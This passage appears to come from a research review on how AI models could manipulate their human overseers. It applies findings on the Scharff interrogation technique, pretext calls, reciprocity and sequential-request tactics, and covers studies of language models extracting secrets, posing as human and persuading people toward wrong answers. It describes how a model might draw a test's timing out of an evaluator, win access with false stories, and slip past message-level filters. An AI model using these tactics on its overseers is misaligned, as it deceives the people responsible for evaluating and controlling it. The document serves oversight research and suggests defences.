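Two trials in Norway tested whether professionals could learn the technique and whether it would improve on their usual methods. *Eliciting information from human sources* reports the first, with 64 police handlers experienced with informants. Half received training in the technique, and the rest used whatever approach they thought best. Each handler then interviewed a police trainee who played the source. The trained handlers obtained more new information and seemed less eager to get it. They asked an average of 1.3 explicit questions, compared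 with eight for the untrained handlers.

The second trial, summarised in *Intelligence gathering* (Saulnier, LaBianca and colleagues, 2018), involved 37 military officers, some of whom took a training course of two and a half hours. Each officer then questioned two students by voice call for up to 20 minutes. On average, the trained officers obtained 9.8 of the 30 new facts available from each pair of students, and the untrained officers obtained 8.3. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The trained officers did finish sooner, after about 16 minutes compared with 20, and asked far fewer questions (7.5 compared with 33.9).

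The clearer difference was in what the students thought they had revealed.

| Officer | New facts revealed per student | New facts the student thought she had revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 7.3 |

On average, students questioned by trained officers estimated how much they had revealed about correctly, while those questioned by untrained officers thought they had revealed far more than they had. The police trial produced the same pattern. So the laboratory finding that people underestimate what they reveal to a Scharff interviewer held only partly when these professionals did the interviewing. Individuals still varied a lot, and 35% of the students questioned by trained officers underestimated what they had revealed, compared with 13% of those questioned by untrained officers.

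The more an officer recounted at the start, the more the student underestimated what she had revealed (correlation strength 0.42). How much he recounted had no clear relation to how many new facts he obtained (0.10). Officers chose how much to recount, so these are only associations, but they suggest that appearing to know everything affects how much people think they have revealed more than how much they actually reveal.

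Most of the students were also poor judges of what the officers wanted. Those questioned by untrained officers were more confident that they knew, averaging 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.0 for those questioned by trained officers. But when the researchers compared the students' lists with the officers' own, the two groups were equally inaccurate. An evaluator's confidence that she knows what a model is trying to get from her may be just as unreliable.

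### Would it work on an evaluator?

The sources in these trials were played by people who had learned about the attack minutes earlier. They had no real friends to betray and could expect to lose a small payment at worst. Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and their close colleagues designed the technique, the scenario and the measures, and ran most of the trials, so independent trials with other scenarios would add more than another trial of the same kind.

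Scharff's prisoners had much stronger reasons to talk than participants in the experiments. Interrogators warned them that an airman who could not prove who he was might be treated as a spy and handed to the Gestapo, and Scharff presented himself as the friend who could prevent it. This threat, which the experiments leave out, may explain some of his success. Luke also notes that researchers have not yet tested every part of what Scharff did.

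The sources in the trials had to reveal something to get help, and part of the technique depends on that need. An evaluator doesn't have to tell the model anything. In the article by Saulnier and colleagues, the law professor Christopher Slobogin points out that it is unclear how well the technique would work on someone who is entirely uncooperative. An evaluator who never discusses the test with the model would probably be hard to draw out. But one who chats about her week is more like the sources, because she is willing to say some things and not others.

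The interviewer also needs some accurate information to begin with. A model that knows nothing about its test can't convincingly appear to know everything, and would do better if it had read the project's documents or learned something from another member of the team. In the military trial, trained officers could use what their first student had told them when they questioned the second. The second student thought the officer had known about 15 of the facts beforehand, whereas the first student's estimate was 12.

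It is unknown how much of the effect depends on rapport. The researchers tested the tactics as a package, so comparing the package with businesslike questions can't show what friendliness contributed. In the military trial, trained and untrained officers made similar use of small talk and empathy, yet the two groups' students differed in how much they thought they had revealed. The untrained officers also put more pressure on their students, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a model could get some of the benefit in a fairly neutral tone, by recounting what it knows and making claims instead of asking questions.

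The technique draws out modestly more information at best, though a count of facts can be misleading. The researchers gave every fact the same weight, but an evaluator who reveals only one thing all month might reveal the day of the test. Luke similarly calls for measures that correspond more clearly to practical outcomes.

For oversight, the source's misjudgement of how much she has revealed matters more than the number of extra facts she gives away. An evaluator who realises she has told the model which session counts can warn her team, and they can change the session. But if she thinks the model already knew, she has no reason to mention it, and her colleagues will trust a result that the model could prepare for. After plain questioning, people tend to think they have revealed more than they have, so they are likely to report too much. The Scharff technique removes this margin of safety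 even when, as with the military officers, it leaves people with a fairly accurate idea, on average, of how much they revealed.

Asking the evaluator only whether she told the model anything new would therefore be a mistake. She could honestly say no, but if someone asked what they had talked about, she might remember that Thursday came up.

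## How do false stories, favours and small first requests win compliance?

An employee who changes her password because a caller asked her to knows what she did, unlike an evaluator who lets slip the day of a test. She usually had a reason that seemed good at the time. A pretext supplies that reason by giving the caller a role, such as a technician repairing a fault, in which the request is routine. Refusing then becomes slightly awkward, because she has to doubt a colleague, hold up a repair or admit that she doesn't know who works in the IT department.

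A model's pretext could be routine. An operator might read "The nightly backup failed and I need write access to run it again" several times a month, and it would nearly always be true. If no backup had failed, she would be granting access that she would have refused if she had known.

### What makes a false call convincing

Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, phoned 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University without the staff knowing about the study. They randomly split the numbers into ten groups of 300 and varied the recorded message, the voice or the caller ID between groups. The standard call used a synthesised male voice and claimed to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, about a lawsuit. Anyone who pressed 1 to continue heard a second recording asking for the last four digits of their Social Security number.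 Because criminals can use these digits for identity fraud, the researchers recorded only whether a person pressed any digit, not which ones.

In all, 148 people entered something. The researchers excluded 37 who then said in a short survey that the call had not convinced them. This left 111 people, or 3.7%, whom they call "possibly tricked". That figure is low mainly because most calls reached voicemail. Of the 256 people who pressed 1 after the first message, more than half entered a digit.

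| What the researchers compared | Possibly tricked | Larger than chance would readily produce? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax agency / university office | 3 of 600 / 39 of 600 | Yes |
| Washington number / toll-free number | 2 of 300 / 12 of 300 | Yes |
| Male voice / female voice | 2 of 300 / 10 of 300 | No |
| No caller name on screen / name on screen | 21 of 300 / 31 of 300 | No |
| Synthesised voice / recorded human voice | 2 of 300 / 6 of 300 | No |
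| Indian accent / American accent | 3 of 300 / 6 of 300 | No |
| Promise of money / threat | 19 of 600 / 23 of 600 | No |

The last column corrects for the researchers having made seven comparisons, any of which might have shown a difference by chance. Without this correction, the difference between the male and female voices would have been significant.

Who the caller claimed to be made by far the largest difference. The university's human resources department had refused to lend its name, so the researchers invented an office called "W-2 Administration", after an American tax form. Its calls warned staff that their pay would be withheld or told them they had earned a bonus. These calls came from a local number, while the IRS calls in the comparison came from a Washington one, but that doesn't seem to explain the result. When the IRS lawsuit message came from a local number, it possibly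 tricked only six of 300 people, while the invented office's threat about pay, also from a local number, possibly tricked 21 of 300.

Tu and colleagues tested faked caller ID by showing the office's name on the phone's screen. The difference it made could easily be due to chance, although they single it out as the key factor in their summary.

These calls involved no rapport, because a machine read out a script and could not respond to anything the person said. A recorded human voice did not do clearly better, but the calls tricked two people in one group and six in the other, so the comparison could only have detected a very large effect. A false story can therefore win compliance by itself if it seems to come from someone who would normally make the request. An AI agent that already works inside a company has that advantage.

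### Test calls to the tax agency

IRS staff were easier to fool when the caller was a person who could answer questions. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005) describes two tests. In August 2001, inspectors and a contractor phoned 100 employees and asked them to change their password to one the caller suggested, and 71 were willing. In December 2004, inspectors phoned another 100, posing as help-desk staff trying to fix a network problem, and 35 gave their login name and changed their password.

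The improvement did not last. In a third test, 61 of 102 employees complied, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*. Only eight of the 102 reported the call as suspicious, the Journal of Accountancy adds. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands found similar compliance rates among staff who had received no warning.

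The exact percentages deserve little weight. In 2004, the inspectors picked their sample by judgement rather than at random, and they made the calls in the same month that the agency's security awareness week ended. No one phoned a comparison group to make the same request without a story. But it is hard to imagine many tax officials changing their password for a caller who admitted to being a stranger, so the pretext probably accounts for nearly all of the compliance.

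The rules were not vague. They told employees never to reveal a password to anyone, whatever that person's position, and never to accept a new one unless it came in a sealed envelope. Staff had to acknowledge these rules before they received access and again every year. The 35 who complied in 2004 gave several explanations:

- They did not know about this kind of trick, or about the rules.
- They were willing to help in any way once they heard that the caller was from the help desk.
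- They were having network problems, so the call seemed genuine.
- They doubted the caller and could not find his name in the agency's email directory, but changed the password anyway.
- They hesitated, and their manager told them to go ahead.

Some also admitted afterwards that they had known they shouldn't do it.

The employees who searched the directory made a sensible check and got the right answer, but then ignored it. They may have had no idea what to do next while a polite man waited on the line. The employees with network problems were unlucky. In an organisation of that size, somebody's connection is always failing, so a caller who tries 100 people will reach a few whose problems fit his story. A model that can read an operator's error logs would not have to rely on chance, because it could base its request on a fault she already knew about.

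### Orders from an unknown doctor

The IRS callers claimed a role but no authority over the people they phoned. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment in which the caller did claim authority. A man posing as a doctor the nurses didn't know phoned hospital wards and told the nurse on duty to give a patient a drug. The dose was twice the daily maximum printed on the box, and hospital rules forbade orders by phone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set about giving the drug before an observer stopped them.

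About half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. The others never noticed it. Encouraging nurses to stand up to doctors might have helped those who had seen the problem, but it would not have helped those who hadn't read the label.

Hofling's team also described the situation to other nurses and asked what they would do. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, reports that neither these nurses nor several of the investigators expected many people to comply. An evaluator who is sure she would refuse a model's improper request may be just as wrong.

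In 1977, Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment, but only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they were free to talk to colleagues. JoVE credits the chance to discuss the decision. That may well have helped, but nurses who handle a drug regularly can recognise a dangerous dose without asking anyone, and the experiment changed both conditions at once. The second study is better read as a test of a different situation than as a failure to replicate the first. A 1995 study found that nurses who had refused improper orders felt more personally responsible than those who had complied.

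Consulting someone did not protect the IRS employees whose managers told them to go ahead. The difference may be that another nurse can pick up the box and read it, whereas a manager who hears that "IT needs to change my password" knows only what the caller has said. An operator who asks a colleague about a model's request should show the colleague the system logs as well as the model's explanation.

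The nurses who noticed the overdose deferred to the doctor's expertise. A model has no rank and can't give an overseer orders, but it can have a lot of expertise. An operator who doesn't understand a model's explanation of why a job needs administrator rights may, like those nurses, assume that the model knows what it is doing.

### Returning favours

False stories change what a request appears to be. Salespeople and fundraisers also have methods for honest requests, and the psychologist Robert Cialdini spent time among them to learn which methods they taught and used. Cialdini and his co-authors trace these methods to six principles, including reciprocity, consistency, liking and authority. They argue that over time professionals keep the procedures that work and drop the rest. That is a good reason to test a procedure, but it doesn't prove that the procedure works, because salespeople can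 keep an ineffective habit for years if it takes little effort.

Reciprocity is the expectation that people repay what others do for them. In Dennis Regan's 1971 experiment, as summarised by Aknin and colleagues (2019), a stranger brought some participants a soft drink they hadn't asked for. Half an hour later, those participants bought twice as many raffle tickets from him as participants who had received nothing. Regan also varied how likeable the man was. This had only a weak effect, and he concluded that people bought tickets because they felt obliged, not because they liked the man. If that is right, a model may win a concession from an overseer by doing her a favour, even if she dislikes the model.

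*Trick with treat* (Happ, Melzer and Steffgen, 2016) tested the same principle with passwords. Students in three towns in Luxembourg asked 1,208 people to take part in a two-minute university survey about computers, which included the question "What is your password?" Some people received chocolates at the start, some just before the password question and some only at the end. The interviewer then revealed the real purpose and asked people whether they had told the truth.

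Melzer and Steffgen (2016), in *Social Engineering by Chocolate*, report results for the 724 people who said they had. The share who revealed their password was 29.8% among those who had not yet received any chocolate, 39.9% among those who had received it at the start, and 47.9% among those who received it just before the question. In the main statistical analysis, only the chocolate given just before the question made a significant difference.

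Leaving out 484 people after the event is risky, because the chocolate could have affected who admitted to lying. Counting everyone, and treating the people who were left out as having kept their password secret, gives lower rates:

| When people received the chocolate | Among those who said they were truthful | Among everyone |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 29.8% | 18% (76 of 426) |
| At the start | 39.9% | 25% (103 of 407) |
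| Just before the question | 47.9% | 27% (101 of 373) |

Disclosure is still seven to nine percentage points higher with a gift, but the advantage of giving it at the last moment nearly disappears. Nobody could check whether the passwords were real. The researchers also did not ask people whether they had felt obliged, so the chocolate may have worked just by putting them in a good mood.

The 29.8% figure is more alarming. These people had received nothing and complied simply because an interviewer using a university's name asked them to. The survey was itself a pretext, and it seems to have had a larger effect than the chocolate.

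Melzer and Steffgen also describe a warm atmosphere among colleagues as a risk factor, but they base this on questions about whether colleagues knew each other's passwords. People who share a password with colleagues may just be careless with it.

Zlatev and Rogers (2020), in *Returnable reciprocity*, found that gifts people could give back were better than unreturnable ones at getting them to do something virtuous, such as starting a healthy habit. Choosing to keep a gift may make the request harder to ignore. An evaluator can't give back a model's help with debugging, so that help is closer to the less effective kind. However, a model does her small favours all day, and experiments with a single can of soda or box of chocolates can't show whether the effects of these favours add up or whether she stops noticing them.

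### Starting small

An operator who has allowed a model to read one log file may find it easier to let it read the whole database. Psychologists call making a small request before a larger one the foot-in-the-door technique. Freedman and Fraser tested it in 1966 by phoning housewives in California and asking some of them a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, they asked the same women to let five or six men into the house for two hours to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the large request.

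In a second experiment, the researchers asked people to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks before to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

The original experiments found gaps in compliance of 31 and 59 percentage points, but later experiments found much smaller effects. A 1984 meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the average effect at only *r* = 0.17, even under the best conditions. When two groups are the same size and half of all the people comply, that is a difference of 17 percentage points, or roughly 58% against 42%. The difference is smaller when compliance is rarer.

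One explanation for the technique is that people who have done a small favour begin to see themselves as helpful. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that several processes are involved, including this change in self-image, a wish to be consistent, and reactance, the irritation people feel when pushed. Because of reactance, a first request that is too demanding could backfire.

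The 1984 analysis found that the delay between the two requests made no difference, which would help a model that works with the same operator for weeks. It also found that the technique worked only for prosocial requests, meaning ones that benefit others. A request for database access doesn't obviously qualify, though a model could present it as a way to spare the team some work.

Granting access in stages is also ordinary good practice. An operator who gives a model one folder and checks what it did there before giving it another is learning from evidence. She should worry if her second approval rests only on the first and would fail the stranger test.

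### Starting large

Refusing a large request can also make people more likely to agree to a smaller one. In 1975, Cialdini and his colleagues asked 72 students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Of those who received just this request, a sixth agreed. Others were first asked to volunteer regularly at a detention centre for two years. They refused, and then half of them agreed to the zoo trip. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Cialdini's explanation is that a person who settles for a smaller request appears to have done the other person a favour, and people feel they should return it.

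Oliver Genschow explains in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* that few people had tried to repeat classic experiments of this sort, partly because they need trained actors and a lot of time. His own team approached 410 people at the University of Cologne with the same requests. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) reports that compliance was about as high as in the original. Students who first received a different small request agreed less often than those who had refused the enormous one, so being asked twice was not enough to produce the effect.

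The average effect across many versions of the technique is much smaller than in the original zoo experiment, which works out at about *r* = 0.35. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* combined 89 comparisons of whether people agreed to a request and 53 of whether they did what they were asked. The effect was *r* = 0.14 for agreeing and 0.08 for doing it. The technique seems to work in a close copy of the zoo experiment but do little in most other settings.

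The University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) reports on an earlier meta-analysis, which found that the door-in-the-face technique got people to agree to a donation, for instance, but had no statistically significant effect on whether they followed through. Newer studies have found a larger effect on behaviour, so not every effect in this field has shrunk.

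When an overseer agrees to a request, that is often the same as carrying it out. An operator who clicks "approve" has nothing left to follow through on, so the larger of the two averages is probably the better guide. A manager who tells a model that she will argue for it in a meeting is more like the people who promised a donation, because she may not follow through.

According to the 1984 analysis, the technique worked only when the second request came soon after the first. A model might ask for administrator rights to a server and, when the operator refuses, ask for access to a single folder, which now looks modest by comparison. The operator can protect herself by judging the second request as if the model had never made the first.

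Research on a related technique, adding "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request, gives a reason to be cautious even about these modest averages. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* combined 52 experiments on 19,528 people and found an average effect of *g* = 0.44 (*g* is a version of Cohen's *d* adjusted for small samples). In the seven studies at low risk of bias, the average was 0.11, with no clear evidence of an effect.

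### Sharing a birthday

Even a trivial coincidence can make a stranger seem more familiar. In *What a Coincidence!* (2004), Burger, Messian and colleagues led some students to believe that they shared a birthday with another participant, who was secretly working for the researchers. She then asked each student to read an eight-page essay and write comments on it by the next day. Of those who thought they shared her birthday, 62% agreed, compared with 34% of the others. In a later experiment, students who thought they shared a fingerprint type with the person asking were more likely to agree if they had heard that the type was rare.

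Each group had fewer than 50 students, and the effects found in first studies this small have usually shrunk when other researchers tried the technique in new settings. An effect half as large would still be useful to a con artist, since claiming a shared birthday takes little effort. A model has no birthday, but it can say that it loves the same obscure novelist as the evaluator. If it says so only because she mentioned him first, it is telling a small false story as well as trying to build rapport.

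### Small talk before bargaining

Most of these experiments involved a single favour between strangers. Negotiation is closer to an overseer's position, because both sides want something and either can say no. In *Long and Short Routes to Success in Electronically Mediated Negotiations* (1999), Moore, Kurtzberg and colleagues had business students bargain by email. Some pairs attended the same business school, and some first exchanged photographs and personal details and chatted a little. Pairs with neither a shared school nor a personal exchange deadlocked most often. Either one alone made deadlock much rarer.

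*Schmooze or Lose* (Morris, Nadler and colleagues, 2002) tested a short phone call instead. Pairs who used the call to get acquainted before negotiating by email were less likely to deadlock than pairs who went straight to business. Because the researchers assigned the small talk, these studies avoid the doubt about cause and effect in the recordings of police interviews. The bargaining also took place in writing, so their results are more relevant to AI models than those of most experiments on compliance.

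But the deals were usually good for both sides, and a deadlock hurt both, so small talk helped people reach an agreement they had reason to want. This does not show that the friendlier person got better terms, or that people would accept a deal they ought to refuse. An evaluator and a model that disagree about a borderline result are in a different situation, because a "fail" may be the correct outcome. The danger is that after three pleasant weeks, a "fail" feels like a breakdown in the conversation.

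### The break-in at Marks & Spencer

In April 2025, intruders got into the computer systems of Marks & Spencer, a large British retailer, which had to stop taking online orders for weeks. That July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a committee of British MPs that the intruders had got in by impersonating someone, and that a third party was involved. He said they had appeared as a particular person, with that person's details, rather than just turning up and asking for a new password.

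Norman did not describe the conversation, but his account suggests why the request succeeded. Help desks routinely reset passwords for people who can't log in, so staff have to verify their identity some other way, and personal details are an obvious choice. After attacks on several retailers that spring, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to review how their help desks verify identity before resetting a password, especially for accounts with extensive access.

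## Can language models draw out secrets and obtain compliance?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people influencing other people. Several research teams have put language models in the same role and measured what people told them or did for them. In each experiment, the researchers gave the model its goal, so the results show what models can do when directed, not what they do unprompted.

### Getting people to talk about themselves

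Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of twelve chatbots. The twelve came from combining three models with four strategies:

- The benign chatbot had only standard instructions to hold a conversation.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information at every turn.
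- The user-benefit chatbot helped with the person's request first and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot helped and asked too, but it also sympathised, told short stories about people in similar situations and promised confidentiality.

Participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and they could talk about anything. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories, from age to credit card numbers. The researchers also compared some of these details with the recruitment website's records and confirmed that 40 people had given false information.

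| Chatbot | Personal details drawn out | People confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close to none | 3 |
| Direct | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | About as many as direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, far more than benign | 4 |

The article plots the amounts without stating averages, so it shows which chatbots drew out more but not how much more. It gives some rates for the largest model. With the user-benefit strategy, 39 of 40 people disclosed something personal, and with the reciprocal strategy 40 of 43 did. They answered 84% and 88% of the personal questions respectively. When the researchers instead offered 50 other people an optional form and promised a more personalised chat in return, only 12 filled in any of it.

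The conversations also drew out more personal details than the form did. One participant wanted advice about a honeymoon. After a few questions from the reciprocal chatbot, they described meeting their partner at 16 and said their mother still opposed the match.

People thought the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and rated them a greater risk to privacy than the reciprocal one. One person said the direct chatbot made them feel "interrogated". The reciprocal chatbot scored about the same as the benign one on trust and on whether its questions seemed relevant and justified. Nobody reported feeling uncomfortable with it, although a few people found its stories about others artificial.

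Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the clear winner, which is fair if the aim is to get honest answers without arousing suspicion, but it did not draw out the most information. The benign chatbot is a weak comparison because it seldom asked for anything personal, so beating it mainly shows that people disclose personal information when asked. The stranger test requires comparing the reciprocal chatbot with the direct one. In that comparison, sympathy reduced how much people disclosed, even though the two chatbots asked for information about equally often.

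In the chat experiment with the friend called John, by contrast, the friendly interviewers obtained more information than the businesslike ones. This may be because the sources in that experiment had a reason to hold back. Most of what Zhan's participants disclosed was their age, hobbies or country, which many people would tell anyone who asked. If friendliness matters mainly when people have something to protect, Zhan's experiment would understate its effect on an evaluator. That explanation is a guess, and the strategies in Zhan's experiment also overlapped, since more than half of the direct chatbots' conversations included help before the questions.

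### Secrets that people had a reason to keep

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run experiments that put people in a position closer to an evaluator's. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk published in December 2025, describes games in which 16,000 people talked with AI systems and had an incentive not to share certain information if their partner was an AI. Gausen, who works at the institute, said the AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secrets.

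The sample is very large for this field, but the talk gives no scores for the AI systems or for human players, and does not name the models. AISI had published nothing about the games on its blog by late October 2026. The missing scores matter because a very large study can detect a very small difference. If humans got the secret in 50% of 8,000 games and models got it in 52% of another 8,000, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. It would be accurate to call the models "superhuman", even though their practical advantage would be slight.

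The rules also allow two explanations for a model's success. Players had a reason to stay silent only with an AI, so they first had to work out whether they were talking to one. A model could succeed by drawing a secret out of someone who knew she should keep it, or by convincing her that it was human. An evaluator knows that she is talking to a model, so only the first skill would help against her.

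### A favour after a week of texting

The next experiment, which did involve passing as human, comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied scams in which fraudsters spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text message before persuading the victim to invest. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards had used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to polish or translate messages or draft replies. The syndicates still left the final request for money to their most experienced staff.

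To see whether a model could do more of the work, the researchers had 22 people text two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a member of the research team, and the other was a system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. The system made small typing errors, paused before replying and started conversations itself. The participants believed both partners were human.

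Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on the scammers' own manuals. On the fourth day, for example, the model pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On the fifth, it mentioned helping a friend improve an app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to install that app, which was harmless. The human partner asked the participant to install a different one.

Participants trusted the model more overall, by a larger margin than chance would readily produce. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. It was smaller for trust that the partner would keep a promise, and could have been due to chance. Participants also sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one called the conversations "almost addictive".

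Of 22 participants, about ten (46%) installed the model's app and about four (18%) installed the human's. With so few people, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%, and the human's from 7% to 39%.

Gressel and colleagues describe the model's advantage as significant, but the totals support that only if nobody installed the human's app alone. Since everyone dealt with both partners, a better test considers only the people who installed one app but not the other. If the four who installed the human's app were among the ten who installed the model's, then six people installed only the model's app and nobody installed only the human's. Six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if the two groups didn't overlap, the split was ten to four, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven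 about 18% of the time.

The gap could have other explanations besides trust. The model recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who texted as part of their job, and they may have put in less effort than a fraudster would. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out before the end. The model and the human partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so anyone who installed an app was doing a favour for a research project as well as for a new friend.

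The model posed as a human, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that pretext from the effect of rapport. AISI warned in June 2026 that people who don't know whether they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information more freely. An evaluator might have felt just as much warmth towards the model, but she would have known that the sick friend wasn't real.

### Steering people towards a wrong answer

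Evaluators and reviewers mostly make judgements, so it also matters whether a model can talk someone into a bad one. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The persuader tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

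The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice might not be helpful. Because 1,242 people took part, the results are far more precise than those from the week of texting.

| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% |
| A person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
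| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Overall, people chose the answer that Claude wanted 67.5% of the time and the answer that a human persuader wanted 59.9% of the time (*d* of about 0.4). When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for the humans. These last two figures overstate the persuaders' influence, because people working alone also got about 30% of the questions wrong. Misleading advice from Claude lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points compared with working alone, and misleading advice from a person lowered it by about eight.

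DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model from late 2024, did less well in a follow-up. It was about as persuasive as the human persuaders overall and somewhat better at steering people to wrong answers. Those humans came from the original experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to a human or to DeepSeek.

Most people who chose Claude's answer had presumably come to think it was right, although Liu and colleagues call following the persuader "compliance". The quiz therefore resembles the evaluator's decision about the opened file more than an operator's decision to grant access, except that nobody will tell the evaluator afterwards which answer was correct.

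Claude's advantage may have come from its confidence. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more absolute words such as "completely". The researchers found an indirect effect through these words, but it is open to the same objection as the indirect effects in the interview studies. Claude's messages were no more positive in tone than the humans', so the result doesn't obviously depend on warmth.

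Persuasion of this kind can also work on questions that have no answer to look up. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make three hypothetical decisions each. Some chose products such as a fitness tracker, while others decided how to handle personal problems such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again.

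The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three advisers. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second secretly aimed to steer the person towards a particular bad option. The third had the same kind of hidden aim, plus a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm and guilt.

For the personal problems, people moved towards a worse option in 42.3% of cases when the adviser had only a hidden aim, 41.5% when it also had the tactics, and 12.8% when it was neutral. For the purchases, people did so in roughly 60% of cases with either adviser that had a hidden aim. The 2025 version of the article gives two different figures for the neutral adviser on purchases, 28.3% and 35.8%, but the gap is large with either figure.

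PNAS published a revised version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the revised version reports that an AI's hidden aim multiplied people's odds of preferring the worse option by about five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and up to 20 for personal problems.

These shifts are larger than the 15 points in the quiz, perhaps because participants didn't have to buy the fitness tracker and hadn't been warned that the advice might be bad. It may also matter that the quiz questions had answers to work out, while these participants had only a preference to express.

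The tactics made no clear difference to people's decisions, but the experiment had only about 40 people in each group and could have missed a modest effect. If the result is right, a reviewer who searches a model's messages for flattery or pressure could miss the influence, because advice can mislead just by leaving out the best option.

### Did people notice?

Most people thought well of the advisers that had misled them. Across both kinds of decision, about 82% of those who talked to an adviser with a hidden aim called it helpful, compared with about 92% for the neutral adviser. An overseer's opinion of a model's helpfulness is therefore poor evidence of the model's aim.

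Some participants became suspicious and mentioned ulterior motives, although Sabour and colleagues had not asked about them. Among those choosing products, 11 of the 38 people whose adviser used the added tactics did so, compared with five of the 38 whose adviser had only the hidden aim and none of the 40 with the neutral adviser. So the tactics may have made people more likely to suspect the adviser without making it more persuasive. Suspicion was rarer in the conversations about personal problems, where seven of 78 people raised it.

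Low suspicion is not quite the same as the misjudgement in the Scharff experiments, where people underestimated how much they had revealed. None of these language-model studies asked participants to count what they had given away. Zhan's participants may have known that they had told the chatbot their age and where they lived, and not minded.

During the week of texting, some people briefly suspected that the model was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations. When it forgot someone's name, for example, it apologised for being forgetful. The researchers then revealed that one of the two partners was an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 people chose correctly, when guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. They must have had useful clues all week, but these did little to help them identify the AI until the researchers asked.

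People can also become less compliant after they catch a model arguing for a wrong answer. In the quiz, compliance with Claude began about 13 percentage points higher than compliance with the human persuaders but fell by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterward, down from 72.6%. Compliance with human persuaders barely fell in the same situation.

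That is encouraging, but it depended on the quiz taker already knowing the answer. The researchers also looked for this pattern after the experiment, and did not randomly assign who would catch Claude out. An evaluator who can check some of a model's claims might become suitably wary of the rest. If she can check only the easy claims, and the model is accurate on those, she might become too trusting.

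Software was no better at detecting friendly manipulation. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 artificial conversations in which a scammer built a relationship over a week, then ran them through three widely used filters for harmful text. The filters raised only a few alarms, all of them false, including one triggered by a teasing compliment about the other person's awkwardness. One of the filters did flag 97.6% of conversations in which the scammer posed as a tax official, because those contained threats and demands. The filters assessed each message separately, and a message asking how someone's day went is harmless on its own. A monitor that reads the whole conversation might do better, especially if it checks for a change from friendly talk to requests.

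### How close are these people to overseers?

None of the participants in these experiments took part as a trained overseer, but what they gave up resembles three of the four kinds of concession an overseer can make.

| Experiment | What people gave up | Nearest concession by an overseer | Did they know it was an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Personal details | Information about the test | Yes |
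| Gausen | A secret in a game | Information about the test | They had to work it out |
| Gressel and colleagues | A harmless favour | Permission or access | No |
| Liu and colleagues | A correct answer, and money | A lenient judgement | They knew it was possible |
| Sabour and colleagues | A better choice, in imagination | A lenient judgement | Yes |

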